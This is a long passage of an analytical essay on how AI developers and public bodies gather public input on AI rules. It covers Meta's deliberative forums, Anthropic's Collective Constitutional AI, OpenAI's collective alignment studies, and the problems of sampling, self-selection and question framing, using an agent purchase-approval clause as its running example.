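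The panels also tended to want a person in charge of important actions. In the Industry-Wide Forum, that person was the user, who would approve what her own agent does, while in Snohomish County it was a public employee, who would make the final decision about someone else. Giving the user control protects her freedom to run her own life, and she can reasonably waive it. A resident applying for a permit has no such power over the official's software, and the rule there is meant to ensure that somebody answers for the decision. A developer should not cite the Snohomish recommendation as support for the purchase clause just because both involve human approval.

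Norms for products can accommodate disagreement more easily than laws and public policies can, because a developer can often give users a setting. In Meta's first forum, between 69 and 75 percent of participants in each country wanted users to control how predictable a chatbot is, so the developer would not have to choose one level for everyone. Taiwan, by contrast, has to make a single decision about fining a platform even if its citizens disagree, and Snohomish County has to handle emergency calls the same way for everybody.

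Some product norms affect people who cannot change the settings, such as a bystander recorded by someone else's smart glasses or a shopkeeper who receives an order from an AI agent. A panel of users can report what users want from those norms, but it also needs to hear from the other people affected. The published results of the Industry-Wide Forum do not mention shopkeepers. A future forum could ask participants whether they want an agent to seek their approval before it buys something for them and, separately, whether developers should require approval for every user. If most people said yes to the first question and no to the second, a developer would have good reason to make approval a default that users can turn off.

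## What have developers learned by collecting views without discussion?

Participants in the events described so far talked to one another. AI developers have also collected the public's views more cheaply, by having people write, vote or rank answers alone at a screen. Anthropic and OpenAI have each documented in unusual detail how they turned the results into rules for a model.

### Collective Constitutional AI

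In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), the nonprofit that later advised the Industry-Wide Forum, asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. They used the answers to write a constitution and trained a model on it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

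Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass / unsure." They can also add statements of their own for others to vote on. Here they had to cast 30 votes first, or vote on everything available if there were fewer than 30 statements. Their instructions explained that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per statement.)

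In pilot tests, people who started with an empty page were often confused and proposed things outside the exercise's scope. The organizers therefore supplied 21 seed statements as examples. Seven came from the constitution Anthropic was already using, and the organizers wrote others to cover a range of opinions, such as one supporting free speech even when it might offend. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds affected the outcome, because participants' own statements soon outnumbered them. This is plausible for the voting but less clear for the statements participants wrote, since the earliest participants had seen little except the seeds when they decided what a suitable statement looked like.

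### From a participant's sentence to a training principle

Moderators reduced the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements too garbled to understand, though they repaired some of the garbled ones. They also removed statements that training on a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." In 2023, they would probably also have removed "The AI should ask before it spends my money," because the chatbot could not spend any. Agents can now send emails and make payments, so both statements describe real choices, and a moderator today would have to keep them.

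The organizers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the estimated shares who agree in each opinion group. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95. This made the two documents comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail, but it also meant that a company document determined how many of the public's ideas were included. The cutoff fell at a score of 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70. Each surviving statement received at most 139 votes on average, and only about a third of participants belonged to the smaller of the two opinion groups. The votes of about 50 people could therefore decide whether a statement near the cutoff was included.

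Three people independently merged statements that made the same point and settled their differences by consensus. Finally, the organizers reworded each statement as an instruction for Anthropic's training method, in which a model produces two answers to a prompt, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model learns from these choices. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

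Huang and colleagues tried to change as little as possible, but this rewording can alter the meaning. The instruction always favors the more deferential of two answers, even when both are respectful enough to satisfy the participant who wrote the original statement. If the purchase clause, "the agent should ask before it buys something," became "choose the response that most seeks the user's approval," training might produce an agent that repeatedly asks for approval before buying something as minor as a bus ticket.

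### What the public's principles changed

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity and impartiality more, and more often described behavior to encourage than behavior to prevent. It also included a principle about being understanding of people with disabilities and adaptable to their needs, whereas Anthropic's opposed discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility.

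The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found the models about equally helpful but rated Anthropic's slightly higher for harmlessness, by a margin that would lead them to prefer it in about 53 percent of comparisons.

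The models also differed in how they handled contentious questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model seems to have declined to answer political opinion questions more often than the other model. Huang and colleagues attribute both tendencies to the principles about objectivity. Participants may well have wanted this combination, but the researchers didn't ask them. They also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. The experiment therefore shows that changing the principles changes the model, but not that participants got what they wanted.

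Opinion on most statements was lopsided. If nobody had voted "pass", the median level of polarization would correspond to a split of about 87 to 13. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign of common ground that could cross partisan divides. But it is easy to agree that an AI system should be both helpful and careful, and the organizers never asked participants which mattered more when the two conflicted. They put each principle into the constitution separately and left any trade-offs to the model. The concert-goer and the person whose agent booked the wrong flight could vote the same way on every general principle and still disagree about the purchase clause.

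Little of what the public wrote reached a product. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause to train a model it deployed. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it described an added principle, taken from this research, that encourages respect for disability rights. Anthropic's staff led the writing of the constitution it published in 2026. That document is mostly explanatory prose instead of a list of one-line principles, so the organizers could not simply paste a winning statement into it.

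### OpenAI's grants and its ranking exercise

In May 2023, OpenAI launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a program that funded outside teams to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. According to OODA Loop, the program led to a Collective Alignment team inside the company. In one funded project, described in Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, researchers asked 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, divisive questions such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who wants advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed participants about the values behind their answers, and participants judged which values were wiser. The researchers compiled these judgments into what they call a moral graph.

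Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) report in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it measures how people felt about the process. Someone can feel well represented by an interview before she has seen the rule a developer derives from it.

OpenAI then ran its own studies. Pilots with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes announced in February in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In August it published a fuller study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 English-reading participants in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where people could reasonably disagree about how a chatbot should respond. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, rated criteria for a good answer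 and could add criteria of their own.

Participants never read the Model Spec, so OpenAI's researchers compared their views with it indirectly, by giving the Spec to a reasoning model and having it rank the same answers. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. That figure probably counts pairs of answers, in which case random guessing would have achieved 50 percent. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

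The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence for the Spec than it appears. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranker had already learned from human preference data, so it might have agreed with participants even without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers with no Spec, or with a version that reversed some of the rules. If agreement stayed near 80 percent, the Spec's wording would explain little of it.

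### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI tried two ways to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read participants' preferences and suggested revisions, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. In the other, a model found patterns of disagreement, drafted revisions and kept those that made the ranker agree more with participants. The automated method could handle far more data, but it missed some subtleties. In one conversation, only the researcher recognized that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

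Staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints. OpenAI was less likely to accept proposals to change rules with higher authority. For the purchase clause, this would mean the public had the least influence over the version users could not turn off.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two commercial summaries of OpenAI's announcement, agree on these outcomes:

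| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted | Clarifies an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | Risk of large-scale, individualized political targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work |

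The next month, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the Spec included several improvements based on the exercise.

The adopted change in the table spelled out a permission that the Spec already gave in more general terms, while the refused one would have altered what OpenAI permits. OpenAI had a fair reason to refuse it, because a participant who ranks four versions of a message to one reader has no occasion to think about a campaign that sends a million different ones. But a briefing could have explained the case against tailored messages. If participants had still wanted them, OpenAI's refusal would have conflicted with informed opinion. The exercise doesn't show whether they would have changed their minds, and OpenAI itself wrote that "more deliberation and expert input is needed" before it makes more consequential changes.

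OpenAI also did not show participants the final wording of its proposals, and it concedes that it may have misinterpreted what they meant. It could probably have checked with them, because 685 of them later returned for another of its studies.

### What participants wrote for themselves

In that later study, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) examined the criteria that participants had rated and written. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, so each written criterion had a rating only from its author.

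One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion discouraged moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for relevant Islamic context to explain why people accept the practice. The dataset included both criteria without reconciling them. In a discussion, someone could have pointed out that a response can explain a custom without preaching about it, which might have satisfied both sides. The researchers also made a condensed version of the dataset with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and the published example omits the request for Islamic context. They acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

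To test the criteria, the researchers used them to score new answers to 140 of the prompts, then had 982 people rank the answers. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. Some gap is expected, because averaging people's rankings removes noise. Still, a developer who relied on the scores would know much more about what the group preferred than about what any one member had reason to accept.

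In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment. The summaries of Spec updates that it issued in October and December 2025 and August 2026 do not mention collective alignment.

### Global Dialogues

CIP collects views across countries through Global Dialogues, a recurring survey series about AI. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced a round, developed with the Industry-Wide Forum, about how far people would trust agents and what they would give up for convenience. It reports that the amount of oversight people want often correlates with whether their society places more trust in institutions or in technology. In Asia, for instance, people had relatively high trust in AI companies and lower trust in government, while the reverse was true in Europe.

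"High" here means 31.9 percent, so most Asian respondents did not express trust in AI companies either. Still, if the pattern is real, a single worldwide setting for purchase approvals would suit some regions better than others. Developers would also benefit from knowing respondents' reasons. Someone may want close oversight of an agent because she has thought about refunds and errors, or because she dislikes the company that made it, and the developer should respond differently in each case.

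### Opinion and considered opinion

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI, August 2025 | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Instructions and answers to common questions | Sample answers to each prompt | Balanced briefing and questions to experts |
| Contact with other views | Voting on other people's statements | Reading AI-written answers that reflect different opinions | Small-group discussion |
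| Chance to reply to an objection | None | None | Several sessions |
| Where the rule's wording comes from | Participants' statements, edited by organizers | Staff and AI models, working from rankings | Organizers, before the event |

These exercises involved some thought. A participant who read 38 statements by strangers probably came across a new idea, and OpenAI's participants had to explain their rankings. But neither exercise gave participants a good way to discover their mistakes. The survey respondent who misunderstands how purchase approval works would vote against the clause on Polis and nobody would correct him, so the exercise would not record his considered opinion.

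Huang and colleagues write that letting participants deliberate could produce a more reflective public voice, and that examples of model behavior would have helped Anthropic's participants connect abstract principles with their results. OpenAI's participants ranked such examples but were given no principles, so they could not see which rules their rankings would support. A developer could combine the two methods by showing participants a draft clause on purchases alongside several purchasing decisions an agent made under it, including one where it missed out on a concert ticket.

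The lack of discussion matters more for some questions than for others. At Meta's first forum, support for chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user fell clearly during deliberation, but German opinion on personalization based on online activity hardly moved. A quick survey would have been misleading only on the first question, but the developer would not have known that. One affordable approach would be to put a list of questions to a deliberating panel, then run quick surveys in other countries only on the questions where the panel's views barely changed. This approach still assumes that people elsewhere would react to a briefing in the same way.

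Polis also has an advantage over a deliberative poll because participants can raise matters the organizers had not thought of. A group of 1,002 is also more likely than a group of 100 to include someone whose agent reorders her medication at night. But her concern might still not get into the constitution. She could not explain it to the other participants, who would see only a single sentence, perhaps "AI should be able to buy medicine without asking." Many would vote against it because it sounds dangerous. A developer who wanted to learn from the exercise would therefore read the statements that lost as well as those that won.

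### How much power passed to the public

A well-informed public can still have no influence, and an uninformed one can have a lot. Ovadya and colleagues separate these questions in their Democracy Levels framework. It rates how much of a decision an organization has handed over to a democratic process, and assesses the quality of the process separately. Applied to the purchase clause, the levels would work roughly like this:

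| Level | Who decides on the purchase clause |
|---|---|
| L0 | The developer decides alone |
| L1 | The developer asks the public, then interprets the answers as it likes |
| L2 | The public process produces the actual clause, which takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | The clause is binding if it is feasible and within the question the developer set |
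| L4 | A binding process starts automatically under agreed conditions, such as before each new shopping agent launches |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues consider Collective Constitutional AI arguably a move from L0 to L1, and they place Meta's forums on AI at L1. Collective Constitutional AI could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its criteria for editing and rejecting statements in advance, and L3 if it had also made a binding promise to adopt the result. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also fits L1, since the company chose the prompts, inferred the proposals and decided which to accept. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, but its designers never meant it to be representative of the public.

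A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organization that binds itself to a poor process may bind itself to a poor decision, and they count informed participants and real deliberation among the marks of a good process. Both exercises were weak on these points, which supports keeping them at L1. Ovadya and colleagues also think individual users should ideally make most decisions about using AI. They see a stronger case for a democratic process when a decision affects third parties who cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Users hardly need a public vote on a default that each of them can change. A shopkeeper whose customers send AI agents has a better claim to a say, but neither exercise was designed to include people in that position.

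At L1, outsiders cannot easily tell why a company rejected what the public wanted. OpenAI gave good reasons for refusing tailored political content, but it gave them after seeing the results, and a company with worse motives could do the same. At L2, a developer would have to publish its grounds for a veto in advance, for instance that a clause is illegal, technically impossible or dangerous in the judgment of outside reviewers. If participants then voted for purchase approvals, the developer could not reject them to protect its sales commissions.

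## Who takes part, and how far do they resemble everyone else?

The more firmly a developer promises to follow a panel's verdict, the more it matters who sits on the panel. The usual method, stratified random selection, invites people by lottery and then holds a second lottery among those who volunteer. Most of the people invited decline.

### Invitations, volunteers and quotas

The first lottery can reach only people on the organizers' list. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, point out that electoral registers may omit immigrants, homeless people and non-voters. The Swiss Citizens' Assembly of 2025 avoided some of these gaps because, according to the University of Zurich's *Sortition*, it used the Federal Statistical Office's records and invited people over 16 regardless of citizenship.

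Usually only 2 to 5 percent of the people invited respond (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*). Spada and Peixoto found a median response rate of 4 percent among 343 mini-publics in an OECD dataset, and nine in ten had rates below 11 percent. The table below gives three examples. The British figures come from *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), and the Belgian figures come from Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs.

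| Mini-public | Invited | Volunteered | Rate | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | about 60,000 | 1,715 | 2.9% | 110 |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 16,200 | 1,070 | 6.6% | 60 |
| Swiss Citizens' Assembly, 2025 | about 22,000 | 2,004 | 9.1% | 100 |

These rates depend partly on what organizers count. Of 5,000 people contacted for a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, 2,742 expressed interest but only 1,155 agreed to enter the lottery, so the rate was 55 percent by the first count and 23 percent by the second. Surveys by letter can also have low response rates. Innovative Initiatives' *Results are in* reports that Luxembourg's prime minister invited 20,000 random residents to complete a 20-page questionnaire on AI, and 12 percent did.

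In the second lottery, a quota sets a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example. Quotas work fairly well for the traits they cover. University of Zurich's *Composition* reports that men, highly educated people and regular voters were all overrepresented among the Swiss volunteers. The second lottery corrected the imbalance between the sexes and most of the other two. The Lisbon Citizens' Assembly had no such quotas, and its members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*

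### How self-selection survives the quotas

Suppose half the public is interested in AI, and an organizer invites 10,000 people to a panel on the purchase clause. If 10 percent of interested people volunteer and 2 percent of everyone else does, the volunteers will include 500 interested people and 100 others, or five interested people in every six. If interest is equally common in every age group and region, that proportion will be the same among volunteers from each one. A panel of 60 can therefore meet its quotas on age and region and still have about 50 interested members, instead of the 30 that would match the public.

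An age quota helps a little if interest varies with age. Suppose 70 percent of the younger half of the population is interested and 30 percent of the older half is. Giving each half 30 seats reduces the interested share of the panel from 83 percent to 80 percent.

Overrepresenting interested people could reverse the panel's verdict. If 40 percent of interested people and 80 percent of the others would support the purchase clause after deliberating, 60 percent of the whole public would support it, but only 47 percent of the panel would. A panel of 600 recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

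Real volunteers do differ from the public in ways like this. Only 4 of Climate Assembly UK's 1,715 volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change. People with that view would have held 6.5 of the 110 seats on a panel that matched the population, so choosing all four would still have left them underrepresented. On these figures, about one in 900 people with that view volunteered, compared with one in 35 people overall.

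In surveys from Luxembourg, the UK and Poland, Talukder and Paulis (*Reconsidering Diversity*) found that members of mini-publics were more interested in politics than the general population, whatever their social background. Politically engaged people also had different views on the topics under discussion. In an Austrian field experiment, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (*Representative Personalities?*, 2024) found that people who responded to standard invitations differed from the population in locus of control, meaning how much they believe they control what happens to them. It is hard to say how that would affect a vote on purchase approvals, because someone with a strong sense of control might insist on approving everything or might feel no need for the safeguard.

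Organizers can set a quota on the attitude they want to balance. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeatedly drawing panels of 40 from 1,151 British survey respondents. It measured how many members would have to be replaced for a panel to match the whole group's levels of concern about climate change. The average was 3.8 members, both for purely random panels and for panels with quotas on seven demographic traits. Adding a quota on party reduced it to 3.6, and adding one on climate concern as well reduced it to 1.4. The experiment did not measure self-selection, because it compared panels with the survey respondents rather than the British public. It suggests that organizers cannot rely on demographic and party quotas to balance opinions on the issue.

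FPS Foreign Affairs lists gender, age, profession, language, mother's nationality and urban or rural residence as the criteria for the Belgian panel on AI. None of them concerns AI. An organizer could ask volunteers how often they use AI and how much it worries them, but would need to know how the whole population would answer. A survey like the one the EPFL AI Center ran in French-speaking Switzerland before holding a citizens' assembly on AI could provide those figures. But if only 12 percent respond, as in Luxembourg, the survey may itself overstate the public's interest in AI.

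### Giving volunteers a fairer chance

Quotas make some volunteers much more likely to be on the panel than others. For example, six people might volunteer for two seats: three young city dwellers, one older city dweller, one young villager and one older villager. The quotas require one young and one older member, and one from the city and one from a village. Only four panels meet these quotas. Three pair the older villager with one of the young city dwellers, and the fourth pairs the older city dweller with the young villager.

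A simple procedure picks one person at random, then a partner who fits the quotas. It gives each young city dweller a 22 percent chance of a seat. LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead draws a whole panel by lottery. It makes the lowest individual chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. Here each of the four panels gets a 25 percent chance, so the older villager has a 75 percent chance of a seat and everyone else has 25 percent. No lottery could raise the minimum further, because each panel includes someone who is on no other panel and the four panels' chances must add up to 100 percent.

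A real pool has too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery among them, and adds whichever new panel would improve fairness most. It stops when no addition would help, then draws one panel from the resulting lottery. Flanigan and colleagues compared it with an older procedure on data from ten assemblies. In one, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 percent. The older procedure gave at least one person a chance of no more than 0.03 percent, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 percent.

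Later researchers have pursued other goals. A volunteer who knows that older villagers are scarce may be tempted to pretend to be one. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses this problem and a rule called Minimax, which makes the highest chance of selection for any volunteer as low as possible. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the choice among panels as random as the quotas allow. None of these goals concerns people who ignored the invitation. In the earlier example, LEXIMIN would treat the 600 volunteers more equally, but about five-sixths of the panel would still be interested in AI.

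### Correcting for who volunteers

Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues designed their 2020 method for that problem. They select each volunteer with a probability inversely proportional to *q*, the chance that such a person volunteers when invited. For a panel of *k* people, volunteer *i* gets a seat with probability

*k* × (1/*q*<sub>i</sub>) ÷ (the sum of 1/*q* over all volunteers).

In the example, *q* is 0.10 for interested people and 0.02 for the others, so their weights are 10 and 50. The 500 interested volunteers and the 100 others each have a total weight of 5,000, so each group gets 30 of the 60 seats, as it should. An interested volunteer has a 6 percent chance of a seat, and an uninterested one has a 30 percent chance. Before anyone answered the invitation, however, everyone invited had the same 0.6 percent chance.

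Nobody observes *q*, a person's chance of accepting an invitation. Organizers know a good deal about volunteers but almost nothing about the people who did not respond, so Flanigan and colleagues compare the volunteers with a general population survey. If graduates are 60 percent of volunteers but 30 percent of the population, they must volunteer at twice the average rate. To combine several traits, the researchers assume that each trait can independently give a person a reason to decline, that *q* depends only on the traits they measure, and that everyone has some chance of accepting.

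The second of these assumptions is the most doubtful for a panel on AI. If the organizer never measures interest in AI, all the volunteers in the example appear to have the same *q*, 6 percent, and five-sixths of the panel will still be people interested in AI. Flanigan and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated population of 60 million and found that everyone had a nearly equal overall chance of selection. But the simulation treated the estimated participation rates as the true ones, so it could not detect an omitted trait. They also left climate concern out of their main analysis because so few unconcerned people had volunteered.

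### Should organizers stop claiming to represent the public?

Spada and Peixoto consider refusal to take part one of the hardest problems to solve in today's mini-publics, because a larger sample does not correct for it. They also object that most panels are small, with a median of 40 members in the OECD dataset. If 60 percent of the public favors a proposal, random samples of that size will usually show support of between 45 and 75 percent. Members also influence one another, so another panel with the same briefing might reach a different verdict. Spada and Peixoto think averaging out such differences would require several independent panels.

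Some organizers argue that requiring a large majority, such as 80 percent, leaves room for error. Spada and Peixoto reply that the people missing from the panel might have changed the others' minds. For example, a panel might back the purchase clause by 90 percent only because none of its members has an agent that reorders their medication at night.

Their criticism does not show that a particular verdict is wrong. As they acknowledge, refusals cause no bias if the reasons for refusing are unrelated to opinions on the issue. Researchers can partly check whether this is so. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared the members of an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality with volunteers who were not selected and with a sample of the population. A developer could ask unselected volunteers and a population sample about the purchase clause, and a difference between their answers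 would indicate self-selection. The developer still would not know what the people who refused would think after deliberating. To find out, it could offer a random few of them much more money to attend and see whether they reached different conclusions from the other members.

Spada and Peixoto would keep mini-publics for other purposes, such as stopping organized groups from taking over a consultation. When President Obama invited questions online, a campaign to legalize marijuana supplied seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget. AI enthusiasts could flood an open forum on AI agents in the same way, but they would find it hard to win most of the places in a lottery.

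Mini-publics can also include people whom existing processes miss. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes an EU-funded project that is testing a separate deliberation for people across Europe who are deeply affected by housing insecurity. A developer could hold a similar deliberation for users who have trouble with confirmation screens. They could explain the burden better than the one or two such users a general panel might include, though their vote would not estimate public opinion.

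### Recruiting people online

Anthropic and CIP recruited participants for Collective Constitutional AI through the survey company PureSpectrum, and Meta used YouGov for its first forum. Such companies typically keep lists of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires for rewards. These people chose to join before any researcher contacted them, so researchers can learn little about the wider public from a list's response rate.

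Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the American population on age, gender, income and geography, but could not match it on race because they relied on the company's demographic data. Researchers can also give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. As Spada and Peixoto note, weighting corrects only for traits the researchers observe, and it is awkward in a mini-public, where members expect their votes to count equally.

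Payment makes an assembly more representative if it brings in people who could not otherwise afford to attend. A small reward for finishing a questionnaire may instead attract people who want to finish many questionnaires quickly. OpenAI did not say in the announcement of its 2025 exercise how it recruited or paid participants, so it is hard to judge whether either effect occurred there.

People can also drop out later. In deliberative polls, organizers can use the first questionnaire to compare those who attend with those who do not. Citizens' assemblies often keep replacements ready, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose them. Online participants can leave just by closing a browser tab. If people who find the questions pointless leave first, those who remain will make the exercise look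 more popular than it was.

Online events also exclude people without a reliable connection or a quiet room for the weekend. Their absence matters even for a rule about software, because the rule also affects shopkeepers who have never used an AI agent.

### Two filters

Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's exercise each had a rule that kept some people out. The error such a rule causes is

(share of people excluded) × (support among those included − support among those excluded).

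Suppose a filter excludes 60 percent of adults, and 75 percent of those excluded support the purchase clause, compared with 55 percent of the rest. The survey will then understate support among all adults by 12 points. The filter does no harm if it excludes very few people, or if the people it excludes have the same opinions as everyone else.

Huang and colleagues' screening questions, listed in their appendix, admitted only people who had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. This is stricter than the paper's description of the filter, which says it excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. The researchers thought the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many of those people would not have discussed it recently,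 so the filter probably excluded well over 42 percent of Americans.

They used the filter because pilots without it produced more spam. But it probably biased the constitution against protections for beginners, such as plain warnings about what a chatbot gets wrong, because people who already know the warnings have less use for them. The direction of the bias is less clear for the purchase clause. Experienced users may find approvals tedious, but people who follow AI news may also have read about agents that bought the wrong thing.

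Researchers could test the filter's effect by admitting a random group without the familiarity questions, using separate checks to catch spam, and comparing the votes of people who would have passed the filter with those of people who would not. If the two groups supported the same principles, the filter made little difference. Huang and colleagues recommend giving communities with little experience of AI more education about it and more time to deliberate.

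OpenAI required participants to read English, though they could explain their rankings in their own language. It acknowledged that the English requirement introduced selection bias. In the United States, where about a third of participants lived, the requirement excludes relatively few people. In Mexico, Chile or Japan, it probably favors people with more education and more contact with foreign media. These participants may resemble Americans more than their neighbors do, so the exercise is likely to understate differences between countries. It may also overstate agreement with the Model Spec, which was written in English, largely by Americans.

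Translating the prompts would not by itself show how much excluding people who read no English affects the results, because people may answer differently in another language. To isolate the effect of language, researchers could randomly assign bilingual participants to read the prompts in English or in their first language. They could then measure the effect of exclusion by comparing the bilingual participants who used their first language with people who read no English. If most people who read no English wanted approval for every purchase and most bilingual participants did not, OpenAI would have a reason to reconsider its default in that country.

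### Which public?

Correcting a sample requires deciding which population it should resemble. Huang and colleagues chose American adults, partly because several of the researchers lived in the United States and knew it well, and they caution that their constitution may not reflect the views of other populations. Americans' share of OpenAI's participants was about eight times their share of the world's population.

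Sampling only a product's current users, whose agents the rule governs, tends to favor whatever rule is already in force. If an agent asks for approval at every step, a person with limited use of their hands may give up on it. A survey of the remaining users would then show that most do not mind the approvals. Developers could reduce this bias by also including people who tried the product and stopped, or who considered it but decided against it.

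A random sample of the whole world would avoid favoring users. Spada and Peixoto mention a similar attempt, a global assembly whose organizers used satellite imagery to distribute invitations at random. But a worldwide sample of 1,000 would include, on average, only one person from a country of 8 million. Even if most of the sample accepted the rule, most people in a particular country could reject it. Public justification means justifying the rule to each person, so a majority in India cannot make up for the objections of people in Portugal.

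For a default, it seems best to draw a separate sample of current and potential users in each country or language area. The developer could then choose different defaults where opinions differ. A hard rule needs a sample from a wider population because users cannot opt out of it. Wherever the rule applies, the developer should also recruit people who deal with agents without having chosen one, such as shopkeepers, and report their answers separately. In a combined sample, a large majority of users could hide most shopkeepers' objections.

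## Who writes the question and the briefing, and how much do they decide?

A panel could match the public on every trait an organizer can measure and still reach a verdict that depends on who prepared the event. Before anyone discusses the purchase clause, somebody has to phrase the question, list the options, write the briefing and invite the experts. Participants seem to change their minds mostly when they work actively with information ("Is it the information or the discussion that changes minds?"), so the people who supply that information have a good deal of influence. Each choice could go at least two ways:

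| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What safeguards should shopping agents have? | Should companies sell agents that can spend money? |
| Options | Always ask, or never ask | Also: ask above a sum the user sets |
| Briefing | Opens with a traveler whose agent booked the wrong flight | Opens with a fan who lost tickets while a request sat unread |
| Experts | An AI developer and a payments company | Also: a shopkeeper and an occupational therapist |

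### Choosing the question

According to Meta, the guiding questions of the Industry-Wide Forum were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The main question at Meta's 2024 forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences for users". Both sets of questions presuppose that companies will offer agents. A participant who thinks nobody should sell software that spends people's money could argue for tight safeguards, but whether such software should be sold at all was not among the guiding questions.

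Suppose 80 of 100 panelists want AI agents to ask before buying, and 55 would prefer that companies not sell such agents at all. If the organizers ask only about safeguards, the developer won't learn about the 55. Nor can the developer cite the 80 as agreeing that the agents should be sold, since they said only what an agent should do if it is on the market.

The developer might reply that it will sell the agent whatever the panel says, so asking about that decision would waste the panel's time. That is a fair reason to ask a narrow question, provided the developer makes equally narrow claims about the answer.

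Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics for the 2023 forum on chatbots together with Stanford, according to Democracy Technologies, a publication that Meta invited to observe. Meta considers a topic suitable if it is significant, broad enough to affect more than one product, and difficult, meaning that it involves hard tradeoffs or that people are likely to disagree about it. The difficulty requirement could screen out questions to which nearly everyone would give an answer the company dislikes. For example, if 95 percent of people would say that an agent must never favor a shop because the shop pays the agent's developer, the question wouldn't count as difficult, and a panel may never consider it.

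Public authorities also choose questions that suit them. Canning Malkin, a researcher on global citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments rarely approach deliberation neutrally, and that they limit its scope before anyone selects experts or participants. In a speech reported in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz made a similar complaint about AI companies. She said that key questions are often excluded, and wondered whether a process commissioned by the organization it is meant to govern can ever provide real oversight.

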